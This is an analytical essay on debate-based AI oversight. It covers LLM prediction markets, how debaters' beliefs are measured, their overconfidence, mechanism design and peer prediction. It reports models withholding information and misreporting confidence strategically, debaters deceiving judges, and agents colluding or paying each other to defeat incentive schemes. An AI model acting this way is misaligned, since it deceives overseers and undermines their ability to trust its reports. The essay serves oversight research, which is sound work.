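Galanis ran another 576 markets in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the correct price:

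| | Four most capable teams, January | Newer models, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the very hard version, the newer models' markets were confidently wrong less often than those of the full set of January teams (10.4% compared with 30.3%). But 66.0% of the newer models' markets ended at a price within 0.1 of 0.5. An overseer who saw such a price might conclude that nobody knew what the judge would decide, even though the traders together had enough information to be certain.

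These markets failed even with a common prior, so a price can be uninformative for reasons other than different priors. Galanis did not vary the priors, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the prices would have been if the traders' priors had differed.

The traders lost £46 each on average in the first wave. Those with higher scores on a general index of model capability earned more, but less when their opponents also had high scores. If traders carried their winnings over to later markets, more capable models would gain more influence over prices in markets where that influence depends on wealth.

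Galanis also tested whether the models would plan ahead. Prompting them to maximise their profit over all rounds, instead of just the current one, had no detectable effect on accuracy, and neither did letting them post public comments. The models withheld information, writing about 84 words on average in their private notes and 40 in their public comments. They were more likely to reveal their signals in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible final rounds in the experiment, even when a market was due to last nine rounds. The first two traders were not reliably more open on their own last turns, when honesty could not have reduced their profit. The models showed little sign of the planning that a profitable bluff requires, so Hubinger's concern about far-sighted traders applies more to systems that plan better.

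## Whether AI agents share a prior and can be made to

Many of the bets in the earlier sections disappear if the agents have a common prior. An overseer that trains its own debaters could try to give them one by using two copies of the same model, training different models on the same data, publishing the judge's past verdicts, or training each debater until it predicts its own win rate correctly. To know whether any of this has worked, the overseer needs a way to tell what a model believes.

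### Inferring a model's beliefs

An overseer has to infer a trained model's probabilities from its reports or choices, because the model does not contain a list of them to look up. A simple check for a common prior is to give both debaters the same material about the judge and ask each how likely the judge is to accept a claim. If their answers still differ, different information cannot be the reason.

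This check assumes that a model's answers express a stable belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested that assumption by having models screen patients for kidney disease, identify the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and predict the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per setting, they asked a model for 16 answers, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred the model's belief, as a single number, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly in about 80% to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models were much less predictable. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the inferred belief, especially in capable models.

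Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for a probability and a decision about medical diagnosis in separate conversations. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model had, adding its decision would not improve a prediction of the true diagnosis based on that probability. The decisions did improve the predictions, so the models had used information that their stated probabilities left out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

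A prior must also be coherent. If someone's probabilities contradict each other, there is a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which they are certain to lose money. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) constructed such bets from the answers of GPT-OSS-120B to 14 questions about each of 100 stock-days. The guaranteed profit from betting against the model averaged about 0.2% of the amount staked and reached 1% on only six of the stock-days. No single distribution fits such answers, so strictly speaking the model has no prior to share, but in practice contradictions of this size matter much less than a disagreement between two agents who assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 to the same claim.

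A debater's beliefs may also change during a debate, so a measurement taken beforehand may not describe them halfway through. Smolin and Wilder let models reason for a while, started several separate continuations from the same point, and compared the beliefs they elicited from each. Beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on.

### Whether stated confidence drives behaviour

A debater's stated chance of winning creates an opportunity for betting only if the debater acts on it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offers some evidence that models do. The models estimated their chances of succeeding at tasks and decided whether to accept contracts for them. Their decisions were consistent with maximising expected utility given those estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the decisions were poor. Debaters who behaved this way would accept losing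 bets because they were overconfident.

Other experiments found gaps between reports and actions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), three failures occurred when a model moving through a grid correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) used a form of chess with hidden information and found that asking about isolated positions overstated performance during the game by 28.4 points for one player and 41.2 for another. These results are a reason to measure a debater's beliefs during the debate rather than in a questionnaire beforehand.

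Agents may also misreport on purpose. *The Confidence Game* (2026) told a model its true chance of being right on each task, which ruled out honest error, and then let it signal its confidence to a user who might delegate the task. The model still chose its signals strategically. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, models sometimes gave a numerical estimate of their chances in their private reasoning. When they did, the confidence they then stated did not match that estimate in 9.4% of cases when different models debated, and in 20.4% when copies of the same model debated and could see each other's figures.

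When nothing depends on the answer, a strong model's stated probability is a reasonable first guide to its behaviour. It is a weaker guide if the debaters know the overseer is looking for disagreement, because two debaters who want to bet can hide their disagreement by both reporting 0.5. An overseer could learn more by offering each debater bets with real stakes and seeing which it accepts.

### Identical copies

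In his reply to Hobson, Kovařík assumed that the debaters would be copies of each other. He could not see how copies would diverge during a debate, though he admitted that this was not a strong argument.

The argument is partly right, because two copies of a model compute the same beliefs from the same input. But debaters receive different inputs, since each is told which side to defend. This difference would not matter if the copies treated their roles as Bayesian agents would, because both know who is defending which side and so neither gains private information from the assignment. The argument fails if the model follows a rule such as "my side will probably win", because copies that apply this rule from opposite sides will disagree.

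Prasad and Nguyen tested this directly. Their debates had three rounds: an opening, a rebuttal and a closing statement. Both debaters wrote each speech without seeing the other's speech from that round. After each speech, they stated their chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100, which the prompt encouraged them to think of as dollars. In addition to the 60 debates between different models, there were three sets of 60 debates between copies. The last two columns of the table give the perceived surplus that the average chances imply:

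| | Opening confidence | Closing confidence | Opening surplus | Closing surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Copies, told the opponent is equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Copies, each seeing the other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Copies, told the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Using copies of the same model reduced the opening surplus by more than a third but did not remove it. By the closing round, copies were about as optimistic as different models had been at the start. Even copies told the exact odds gradually became more optimistic.

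The debates with visible bets come close to a test of Aumann's agreement theorem. Agents with a common prior who keep seeing each other's probabilities should move towards agreement. Here the two sides' stated chances of winning added up to 127% at the start and 148% at the end. Some models may have inflated their visible bets for effect, but the increase was about the same when the bets were private.

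Models differed widely, which the averages don't show. When told only that their opponent was equally capable, copies of one small DeepSeek model put their chance of winning at 76.7%, and copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet put theirs at 56.3%. Copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 43.3%, so the two sides' chances added up to less than 1, and they might have preferred to insure against losing than to bet on winning.

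Two copies of a model may also have unequal chances of winning a debate. In the debates between different models, the AI jury chose the side opposing the motion 71.7% of the time. If that tendency also held for copies, accurate debaters would have put their chances at about 72% and 28% instead of 50% each. Those answers would still have added up to 100%, so the surplus remains a sign of incompatible beliefs.

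Prompting can partly reduce the overconfidence. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider both why they would win and why their opponent might, average confidence rose more slowly over the debate, from 67.0% to 70.1%, but most of the opening overconfidence remained.

These were models from early 2025, but later ones overrate themselves in other tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three coding agents succeeded on 22% to 35% of their tasks, and all overestimated their success. They had no opponent, so overconfidence in debate may come less from advocacy than from a general tendency to overrate one's own work. Copies of a model would share that tendency, so in a debate each would overrate its own case and they would disagree about which was stronger.

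### Shared training data

Models from different developers have learned from much of the same public text. Aumann's defence of common priors suggests that they should hold similar beliefs, since they have had similar evidence. This assumes that the same data lead different models to the same conclusions, and that the data include information about the judge.

An overseer cannot safely assume that AI agents share a prior or can be made to share one. Models differ in their design, their random starting points and the feedback they receive after the initial training, so they can fit the same text equally well and still generalise differently. They are most likely to differ on questions that the text rarely covers, which probably include questions about a particular overseer's judge.

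*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) shows how much agents' errors can vary on the same task. Each agent looked for a pattern in financial returns, submitted a forecasting model, and stated the probability that it would beat a simple benchmark in later data. When the agents concluded that they had found a pattern, the results were:

| Agent | Average stated chance | Actual success rate |
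|---|---|---|
| Opus | 59% | 41% |
| Sol | 69% | 48% |
| Terra | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% |

Opus and Qwen3-32B stated similar chances of success, but Opus was too optimistic by 18 percentage points and Qwen3-32B by 46. Because each agent was rating its own work, the figures do not prove that their priors differed, but they do suggest that an overseer should not count on agents with similar backgrounds to make similar errors. A more direct test would be to train two models on the same data from different random starting points and ask both to predict the same judge's decisions.

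### Publishing the judge's record

An overseer could give the debaters better evidence by publishing the judge's past verdicts. If both debaters study the same record, their beliefs should move towards what it shows and therefore towards each other. This works best if they interpret the record the same way and expect the next case to resemble the earlier ones.

Carro and colleagues found that models often switch sides to suit a described judge, so debaters would probably use such a record too. Before the debates, the researchers measured the opinions of four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on 300 moral and other contested questions, asking each question five times and taking the most common answer as the model's opinion. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

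They then wrote descriptions of judges whose views clashed with these opinions. For example, a model that put duty above revenge read about a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. The increase in switching was significant (p < 0.0001). The two GPT models switched more often when they faced an opponent, while the other two switched more often when they had to persuade the judge without one.

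Past decisions by the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, would have predicted the verdict better than these descriptions. When both debaters spoke at the same time, the judge gave its usual answer to a question in 84.5% of the repeated debates on average, whoever was arguing. Two debaters who knew its usual answers could have predicted most verdicts and would largely have agreed about them.

A useful record would also have to show who argued each side. In these simultaneous debates, o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% of the time, and all four models were more persuasive when they defended their own opinions. Carro and colleagues call their measure of these opinions relatively weak. It also measured what the models thought was right, not how they expected the judge to decide, so it cannot show whether two debaters shared a prior about the judge.

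Publishing debate results can fail to give debaters a shared prior if they disagree about what the record means. Suppose honest debaters won 70% of the published debates. Debater A takes this rate as typical, while debater B suspects that the overseer left out embarrassing cases, so B learns less from the same record. Publishing every verdict, or a random sample that outsiders can check, would remove some of this doubt.

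The record can also go out of date when the judge changes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about science and technology before different judges. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% and that of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). A debater that had learned from GPT-5.2's verdicts that true arguments tend to win might overestimate how often they would win before Claude Sonnet 4.

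Even a change in the judge's instructions may affect whether a debater learns to argue for or against what it believes. Models won more debates when they argued for what they believed, but when Carro and colleagues asked GPT-5-chat to compare individual arguments, it rated those that contradicted a model's own opinion as clearer and more relevant.

### Training on win rates

An overseer could instead use a proper scoring rule to train each debater to predict its own chance of winning. A debater is calibrated if it wins 70% of the debates in which it gives itself a 70% chance, and likewise for every other probability. If both debaters are calibrated over the same set of debates, their stated chances add up to 1 on average, because exactly one of them wins each debate. The average surplus in Prasad and Nguyen's debates would therefore disappear.

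But debaters can be calibrated about winning and still disagree about the judge. In the earlier example with two kinds of judge, two honest debaters each win half the time whichever kind they face. Suppose A thinks the judge is careful with probability 0.9, and B thinks the probability is 0.5. Both correctly predict that they will win half the time, so training does not correct either belief about the judge. They can still bet against each other on which kind of judge they have.

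The overseer can expose the disagreement only by setting honest debaters against deceptive ones during training. If 60% of judges are careful, the honest side wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of these debates. A would have predicted 84% and B 60%, so both can use the results to correct their beliefs about the judge. The overseer therefore has to let some debaters practise deception to teach debaters what the judge is like.

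Calibrated debaters can also make bad bets if they ignore what an opponent's offer implies. Suppose A cannot tell its strong cases from its weak ones and always gives itself a 50% chance of winning. B can tell them apart and knows that A wins 80% of debates when its case is strong and 20% when it is weak. If strong and weak cases are equally common, both debaters are calibrated. When A's case is weak, B offers to sell A a ticket for 0.45 that pays 1 if A wins. A expects to gain 0.05, and B expects to gain 0.25.

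The no-bet theorem implies that A has made a mistake. The actual win rates supply a common prior, and if A understood B's offer, it would lower its estimate to 20% and refuse the bet. Training on ordinary debates would not teach A to do this, because A is already calibrated on them. A would also need feedback on debates in which its opponent had offered a bet.

There is little evidence yet that training can produce the necessary calibration. The estimator that Guan and Hou trained on a judge's rulings did not improve steadily. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, models attempted a series of contracts and could see the results of their earlier attempts. They failed half of the time but still predicted success more than half of the time. The series was short, though, and an agent that began 73% confident of success and gave that opinion the weight of ten observations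 would still be 63% confident after four successes in eight attempts. Seeing a few past results didn't correct the models' overconfidence, but longer training still might.

### When repeated feedback makes beliefs converge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two Bayesian agents who observe the same sequence of events will eventually make nearly the same predictions about its future, provided that their priors give probability zero to the same sets of infinite sequences. Each agent is then certain that their predictions will converge.

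For example, suppose debaters A and B both think that the share of careful judges is either 80% or 30%, and that the overseer draws judges independently and reveals their type after each debate. A gives the higher share a probability of 0.9, and B gives it 0.1. A therefore puts the probability that the next judge is careful at 0.75, and B puts it at 0.35. If eight of the next ten judges are careful, that result is about 209 times as likely under the higher share as under the lower one. A's prediction rises to 0.80 and B's to 0.78, so the gap shrinks from 0.40 to about 0.02.

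Now suppose A is certain that the share is 80%, and B is certain that it is 30%. Both still give every possible run of ten judges some probability, but each gives probability zero to the long-run share the other is certain of. Neither ever changes its prediction, so the gap stays at 0.5 however many judges they see.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats language models in repeated games as approximately Bayesian learners and assumes that they give every event that can occur a probability above zero. Language models usually give some probability to every possible next word, so they rarely rule out a short record. As the example shows, this is not enough for convergence. A model must also not rule out the long-run pattern that its opponent expects, which is much harder to check.

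The theorem does not say how fast agents converge, and this matters for rare questions. Suppose A starts at 0.8 and B at 0.3 for the chance that a judge will accept a certain type of argument, and each gives its opinion the weight of ten observations. After both have seen the same n verdicts on such arguments, their predictions differ by:

0.5 × 10 / (10 + n)

If this type of argument appears in one debate in a thousand, 10,000 debates provide only ten relevant verdicts, and the gap is still 0.25. If it appears in every debate, the gap falls to about 0.0005. The debaters may agree about routine questions but still disagree enough to bet on unusual ones, where an overseer may need the most help.

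A changing judge limits learning in a similar way. If the overseer replaces the judge after every 50 debates, the gap for an argument that appears in every debate falls to about 0.08 before each replacement, then returns to 0.5 if the debaters regard the new judge as unrelated to the last. They can do better if they learn how judges vary, but they may also start with different beliefs about that.

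Feedback also cannot correct beliefs about arguments the judge never hears. Two debaters who always cite sources can keep disagreeing about what would happen if they didn't, and that disagreement may determine whether one of them tries deception.

### Shared mistakes and shared blind spots

A common prior removes a reason for agents to bet against each other, but debaters who agree that few judges are careful will still deceive. If the debaters are right about the judges, training on the judges' verdicts will only confirm that deception wins.

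Making debaters alike also increases the chance that they miss the same errors. Suppose each debater overlooks 20% of false citations. Both will miss a given false citation 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they are copies that always overlook the same ones. When both miss it, the judge hears no objection and may take that as evidence that the citation is sound.

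*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found related problems when copies of the same model discussed questions together instead of competing before a judge. On a set of hard mathematics questions, copies of a Ministral model reported an average confidence of 98.1% after discussion but were right only 14.4% of the time. Confidence was also a poorer guide to accuracy after discussion than when a model corrected itself alone. On a set of hard general-knowledge questions, a Qwen model was 4.2 percentage points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when it worked alone, but only 1.4 points more after discussion. Competition gives debaters a stronger reason to look for errors, but it cannot make a copy find an error that the model is unable to detect.

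Ideally, debaters would know different things about the question but hold the same beliefs about the judge. Different knowledge helps them find each other's errors and does not by itself lead them to bet against each other. Training both on the same judge's verdicts while giving them different sources or tools would be a step toward this. Using models from different developers would probably do more to keep them from sharing blind spots, but would make a common prior harder to achieve.

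### Agents from different developers

Jesse Clifton calls this difficulty the prior selection problem. He considers several principals, such as companies or governments, that each deploy an AI agent. Each agent has private information, and there may be many reasonable priors about what the others know or can do. An agent's beliefs may be a complicated product of its neural network, and unless the principals coordinate, nothing leads their agents to the same beliefs. Clifton adds that such beliefs are hard to correct by experience, since agents rarely observe each other's private information directly.

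In his main example, one agent threatens another, which doesn't know whether the first is committed to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target loses 4 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. The target gives in if it thinks the threatener is committed with probability above 0.4. The threatener puts this probability at 0.6 and assumes the target does too, so it commits itself and makes the threat. But the target puts it at 0.2 and refuses. The threatener then carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If both had used 0.6, the target would have given in, and if both had used 0.2, the threatener would not have made the threat.

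Principals could try to avoid this by agreeing on how their agents learn. If that is too much to coordinate, they could agree on a narrower procedure for high-stakes encounters. Averaging the agents' reported probabilities would give the target of a threat a reason to lie about how credible the threat is. Clifton suggests that the principals instead choose in advance a measure of how well a probability fits the evidence both agents have seen, and that the agents use whichever probability fits best. One reader objected that principals who could coordinate so closely might as well deploy a single agent. Another replied that there are good reasons to want many agents, such as avoiding a single point of failure, and that principals may be able to agree on some priors without agreeing on everything.

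An overseer that trains both debaters is in a stronger position than Clifton's principals because it can show both debaters the same verdicts. If it hires debaters from two developers, it could ask the developers to adopt Clifton's procedure for beliefs about the judge, using the published record as shared evidence. If honest debaters had won 66% of past debates against deceptive ones, both agents would start with a 66% chance that the honest debater wins the next such debate. The developers would still have to agree on which past debates were relevant. A debater could also use the agreed figure in its reports but keep arguing and betting based on a different one.

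## Mechanisms that need no common prior

An overseer that cannot give its agents the same beliefs can look for rules that work whatever the agents believe. Some problems have such rules, but each rule replaces the common prior with another assumption.

### Incentives that hold for every belief

In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson criticised game theorists for treating too much as common knowledge. Bidders may all know the rules of an auction, but they rarely know each other's probability estimates. *Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) extends this criticism to mechanisms and works out what a designer can still achieve without this knowledge.

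Robust mechanism design separates what an agent knows about payoffs, called its payoff type, from what it believes about the other agents. A type space lists the combinations of payoff types and beliefs that might occur. Bayesian incentive compatibility requires honesty to be optimal on one type space, while a robust mechanism must make it optimal on all of them, including those without a common prior.

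Bergemann and Morris illustrate the theory in *An Introduction to Robust Mechanism Design* with an auction in which the object's value to one bidder depends partly on what another bidder knows. In a small version with invented numbers, an overseer can give a block of computing time to agent A or agent B, and each agent privately knows whether it has a promising lead. The time is worth 2 to either agent if neither has a lead, 4 if one of them does and 6 if both do. The overseer wants A to get the time unless only B has a lead.

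B gets the time only if it alone reports a lead, and it then pays 3. If A is honest, the time is worth 4 to B with a lead and 2 without one, so B is honest too.

For A, suppose the overseer charges a flat 3.5 if A reports a lead. If A reports none, it pays 2 when it gets the time. A's expected gain depends on how likely it thinks B is to have a lead:

| A's probability that B has a lead | A has a lead: honest | A has a lead: lies | A has no lead: honest | A has no lead: lies |
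|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

If A's belief is 0.5, it is honest in both situations. At 0.2 it hides a lead, and at 0.9 it invents one.

The overseer can fix this by basing A's price on B's report. A pays 2 for the time if B reports no lead and 5 if B reports one. When B has no lead, A gets the time for 2 whatever it says. When B has a lead, an honest A with a lead gains 6 − 5 = 1, and an A without a lead would lose 1 by claiming to have one. A therefore has no reason to lie whether or not B has a lead, so the rule is ex post incentive compatible.

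The same example shows why a rule must pass this test to work for every belief. Under the flat charge, an A that has a lead and is certain B has none expects to gain 0.5 from honesty and 2 from lying, so it will lie. A rule that works for every belief has to cover this one. Conversely, if honesty is at least as good as lying against each of B's types, it is at least as good on any weighted average of them.

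Knowing that the agents share a prior would not help an overseer who does not know which prior it is. The prior might make A almost certain of B's type, and honesty has to remain optimal as the probability A assigns to that type approaches 1.

Bergemann and Morris prove that the two requirements coincide in separable environments. These include settings where the designer wants a single outcome for each combination of payoff types, and settings where agents value money in the same way whatever else happens and the designer can set any payments. In the second kind of setting, asking A for its beliefs and offering it bets would not let the overseer allocate the time in any way that ex post payments could not, because the overseer could charge every A the prices it would charge an A that was certain of B's type.

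The equivalence can fail if payments must balance. Debate has a similar restriction because each debater wins only what the other loses, so a debate protocol may sometimes need less than ex post incentive compatibility.

### What belief-free incentives leave out

With a rule like the one for computing time, an overseer can use agents from different developers without measuring their beliefs about each other's information. But A still has to expect B to be honest, because if B claimed a lead it didn't have, an honest A with a lead would pay 5 for time worth 4. The dominant-strategy debate protocol described earlier removes this requirement too, but both guarantees assume that the judge behaves as modeled.

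The mechanism also doesn't stop agents from paying each other outside it. Suppose both agents have leads and know it. A gains 1 by reporting honestly. If A hides its lead, B gets time worth 6 for a price of 3. B can pay A 1.5 to report no lead, which leaves A better off by 0.5 and B by 1.5. The agents don't disagree about anything, and the overseer's prices are still ex post incentive compatible.

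UK AISI's research agenda includes the question of whether robust mechanism design can relax the modelling assumptions behind alignment proposals. UK AISI is more concerned with actions the designer hasn't thought of than with unknown beliefs. It cites Gabriel Carroll's 2015 result that a linear contract, which pays the agent in proportion to the results, is best for a principal who doesn't know what the agent can do. The result assumes that the agent can't severely harm the principal, for example through sabotage. UK AISI doesn't want to assume this of an AI system, and asks which mechanism best balances reducing the probability of harm against keeping the model useful. A side contract between agents is another action that the designer may have left out.

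Agents might also see each other's reports before making their own. In *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*, Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2026) consider the case where the designer cannot prevent this. In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder pays its own bid, a bidder that sees its rival's bid can win by bidding slightly more, even if it values the object less. Ex post incentive-compatible equilibria always survive such leaks if the agents do not randomise, but may not if they do.

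Häfner and colleagues have results on which outcomes a designer can achieve, and they extend these to agents with different priors about who sees what. Their results on revenue don't carry over. A designer who knows the agents' mistaken beliefs can earn more than the maximum possible without leaks. The designer therefore has a reason not to correct those beliefs, as does an overseer who sells bets.

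### Paying agents for predicting each other

Robust mechanisms of this kind still rely on the overseer knowing how outcomes affect the agents. Peer prediction is meant for a different problem, where the overseer can never check the answers it receives. It rewards an agent according to how well its answer predicts another agent's answer.

Suppose A and B separately inspect a long argument for flaws. Each finds one with probability 0.6. If A finds a flaw, B does too with probability 0.8, and if A finds none, B finds one with probability 0.3. In the classic method, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2005, the overseer uses A's report to forecast the probability that B reports a flaw. The forecast is 0.8 if A reports a flaw and 0.3 if A does not. The overseer then pays A by scoring this forecast against B's actual report with a proper scoring rule.

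If B is honest, A expects a higher quadratic score from honesty, so A will be honest too. When A has found a flaw, it expects 0.84 from reporting it and 0.59 from hiding it. When A has found none, it expects 0.79 from saying so and 0.54 from inventing one.

The method needs a common prior when the overseer turns A's report into a forecast of B's. Suppose A thinks flaws are harder to find than the overseer assumes. A puts the chance that B reports a flaw at 0.4 before looking and 0.5 after finding one. The overseer converts "flaw" into a forecast of 0.8 and "no flaw" into 0.3. Since 0.5 is closer to 0.3 than to 0.8, A expects a score of 0.71 from hiding the flaw and only 0.66 from reporting it.

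Jens Witkowski and David Parkes showed in 2012 how to avoid this by asking each agent for two predictions. A gives the probability that B will find a flaw, once before inspecting the argument and again afterwards. If the probability rises, as here from 0.4 to 0.5, the overseer infers that A has found a flaw. The overseer infers B's finding from B's predictions in the same way, and scores both of A's predictions against it. A's pay doesn't depend on what the overseer infers about A, so A does best by giving its true probabilities, whatever prior it started from.

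The agents no longer have to agree on the numbers, but each must think that finding a flaw makes it more likely that the other will find one. The overseer also has to ask for the first prediction before the agent sees the material, which should be easy with a language model because a fresh copy hasn't seen it. However, the incentive to report a flaw can be weak. To hide the flaw, A would have to give a second prediction below 0.4, which would lower its expected score by only slightly more than 0.01. An outside payment of 0.02 would be enough to make A hide it.

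Agents can also coordinate on an answer that has nothing to do with the argument. In the classic version, A and B each receive 0.96 if both always report a flaw, compared with an average of 0.82 if both are honest. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so always reporting a flaw is also an equilibrium.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a version of peer prediction that removes this reward for empty agreement. A third model, the expert, predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The participant whose answer the expert has just read earns the improvement:

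log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

The expert earns a logarithmic score for its own predictions, so it also has a reason to be honest. In the example, honest participants earn about 0.13 on average, using natural logarithms. If A and B always report a flaw and the expert knows this, the expert can predict B's answer perfectly without A's help, so A earns nothing.

Qiu and colleagues state a theorem that when participants and experts share a prior over everyone's answers, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average payoff. This protection against empty answers depends on the expert learning what the participants are doing. An expert that kept expecting honest reports would raise its forecast from 0.6 to 0.8 each time A reported a flaw. Two colluding participants, a case the theorems do not cover, would then receive about 0.29 each,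 more than twice the payoff from honesty.

In a further theorem, each participant and expert has its own prior, drawn independently from the same population of priors. With enough participants and experts, and a small change to how the method combines the experts' predictions, honesty is approximately an equilibrium. A lie that might fool one expert whose beliefs the agent knows is unlikely to work on a large and varied group.

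The guarantee says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no agent can gain more than ε by lying alone. It requires at least this many participants and this many experts:

(16(I + L) / ε) · log((I + L) / ε + K / δ)

K is the number of possible answers. The parameter I limits how much one agent's answer can reveal about another's, and L limits how far the agents' priors can differ, both on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the question has two possible answers and I and L are both 1, so neither learning an answer nor switching to another agent's prior changes a probability by more than a factor of about 2.7. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,310 participants and 1,310 experts. If one agent rules out an answer that another considers possible, L is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

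The experiments used far smaller groups. Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields, such as mathematics, law and medicine. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to restore its accuracy by training it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each containing one answer with a high peer prediction score and one with a low score. The answers came from four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, and the only expert was a model with 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a seven-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

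They also tested whether the scores could identify which copies of a model had instructions to deceive. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger, and it worked better with larger groups of participants and experts, which is consistent with the theorem.

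These results are encouraging for an overseer with weak judges, but we can learn little from them about agents with different priors. The deceptive models followed an instruction to lie rather than searching for the lie that would score best. In the training experiment, only one of the four copies had been told to lie, so an answer that helped to predict the others was usually an honest attempt. If most participants shared a misconception, the same score could reward it.

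### Agreement without a common prior

An overseer could have agents that disagree talk until they agree, instead of scoring them. Aumann's agreement theorem doesn't cover how long this would take, but Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two agents with a common prior need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.1 this is about 1,000 messages, ignoring constants, regardless of the number of states of the world.

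*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies agents that start without a common prior. The agents exchange their current estimates, and each rules out the states that do not fit what it hears. Eventually a single prior could have produced all their remaining beliefs, so they adopt it and continue as Aaronson's agents would. For two agents and one question, Nayebi's bound is on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of states. The bound soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 states and thirty give more than a billion.

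Even this result appears to need a condition that Nayebi's theorem doesn't state. If the debaters who put the probability of a careful judge at 0.8 and 0.3 have no private information and know each other's probabilities, they would repeat those estimates in every state. In Nayebi's model, an estimate is informative only if it would have been different in some other state, so neither debater would rule out any state and the gap would stay at 0.5.

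*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) adds lower bounds on the communication needed to reach agreement. With N agents and M objectives, any method needs on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits in some cases. Doubling the number of agents quadruples this bound, and doubling the number of objectives doubles it. Nayebi concludes that developers should align AI systems with a short list of values and concentrate oversight on the situations where mistakes are most dangerous.

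This general bound doesn't depend on how far apart the priors are. A stronger bound, on the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), does depend on that distance, which ν measures. It applies to methods in which agents first construct a common prior and each message changes their beliefs only gradually. With D = 1,024 states, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the term for different priors, Dν, is about 102 and the term for precision, log(1/ε), is about 7 (using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants). When agents have a common prior, Dν is zero.

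Nayebi also shows that agents with limited computing power who have to learn each other's beliefs by sampling may need on the order of 1/ν samples to notice that their priors differ by a small amount ν. If one agent gives an event a probability of one in a million and the other gives it zero, they may need about a million samples. An overseer could easily see agreement in ordinary cases and miss a disagreement about a rare and dangerous one.

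In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2025), Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth replaced the common prior with conditions on the agents' track records. Each agent's predictions must be calibrated both overall and among the cases in which the other agent has just made a particular prediction.

The debater that always gave itself a 50% chance of winning, and lost money to an opponent that could tell strong cases from weak ones, was calibrated overall. But it would fail this stricter test, because it won only 20% of the debates in which its opponent put its chance at 20%. To pass, it would have to say 20% in those debates and 80% in the others, and its forecasts would then match its opponent's.

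Calibration of this kind leads to agreement because each correction makes the predictions more accurate. When the debater moves from 50% to 20% or 80%, its average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.16. This reduction of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 change in its prediction. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so large disagreements cannot continue for many rounds. The agents need no prior for this, but they need many past cases with known outcomes, which an overseer may not have for rare questions or a new judge.

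Neither approach makes agents truthful towards a judge. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) describe agreement protocols as methods for cooperative agents, because the protocols assume that every agent states its true belief in every round. Nayebi notes that strategic misreporting can only make agreement harder. Agents rewarded for agreeing could settle on a number in advance, like the forecasters who hid their beliefs of 0.8 and 0.3 by both reporting 0.55.

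Honest agreement can also be uninformative. In the earlier example of two traders who each read one study, both would immediately agree on 0.5, although together they know the answer. Debaters who agree that their judge is credulous will still deceive the judge.

### Competition between advisers

Collina and colleagues drop the assumption that agents cooperate. A user, Alice, consults several AI systems, each with its own aims, and then chooses an action. It is enough that some weighted average of the systems' aims comes close to hers, even if none of the systems shares her aims.

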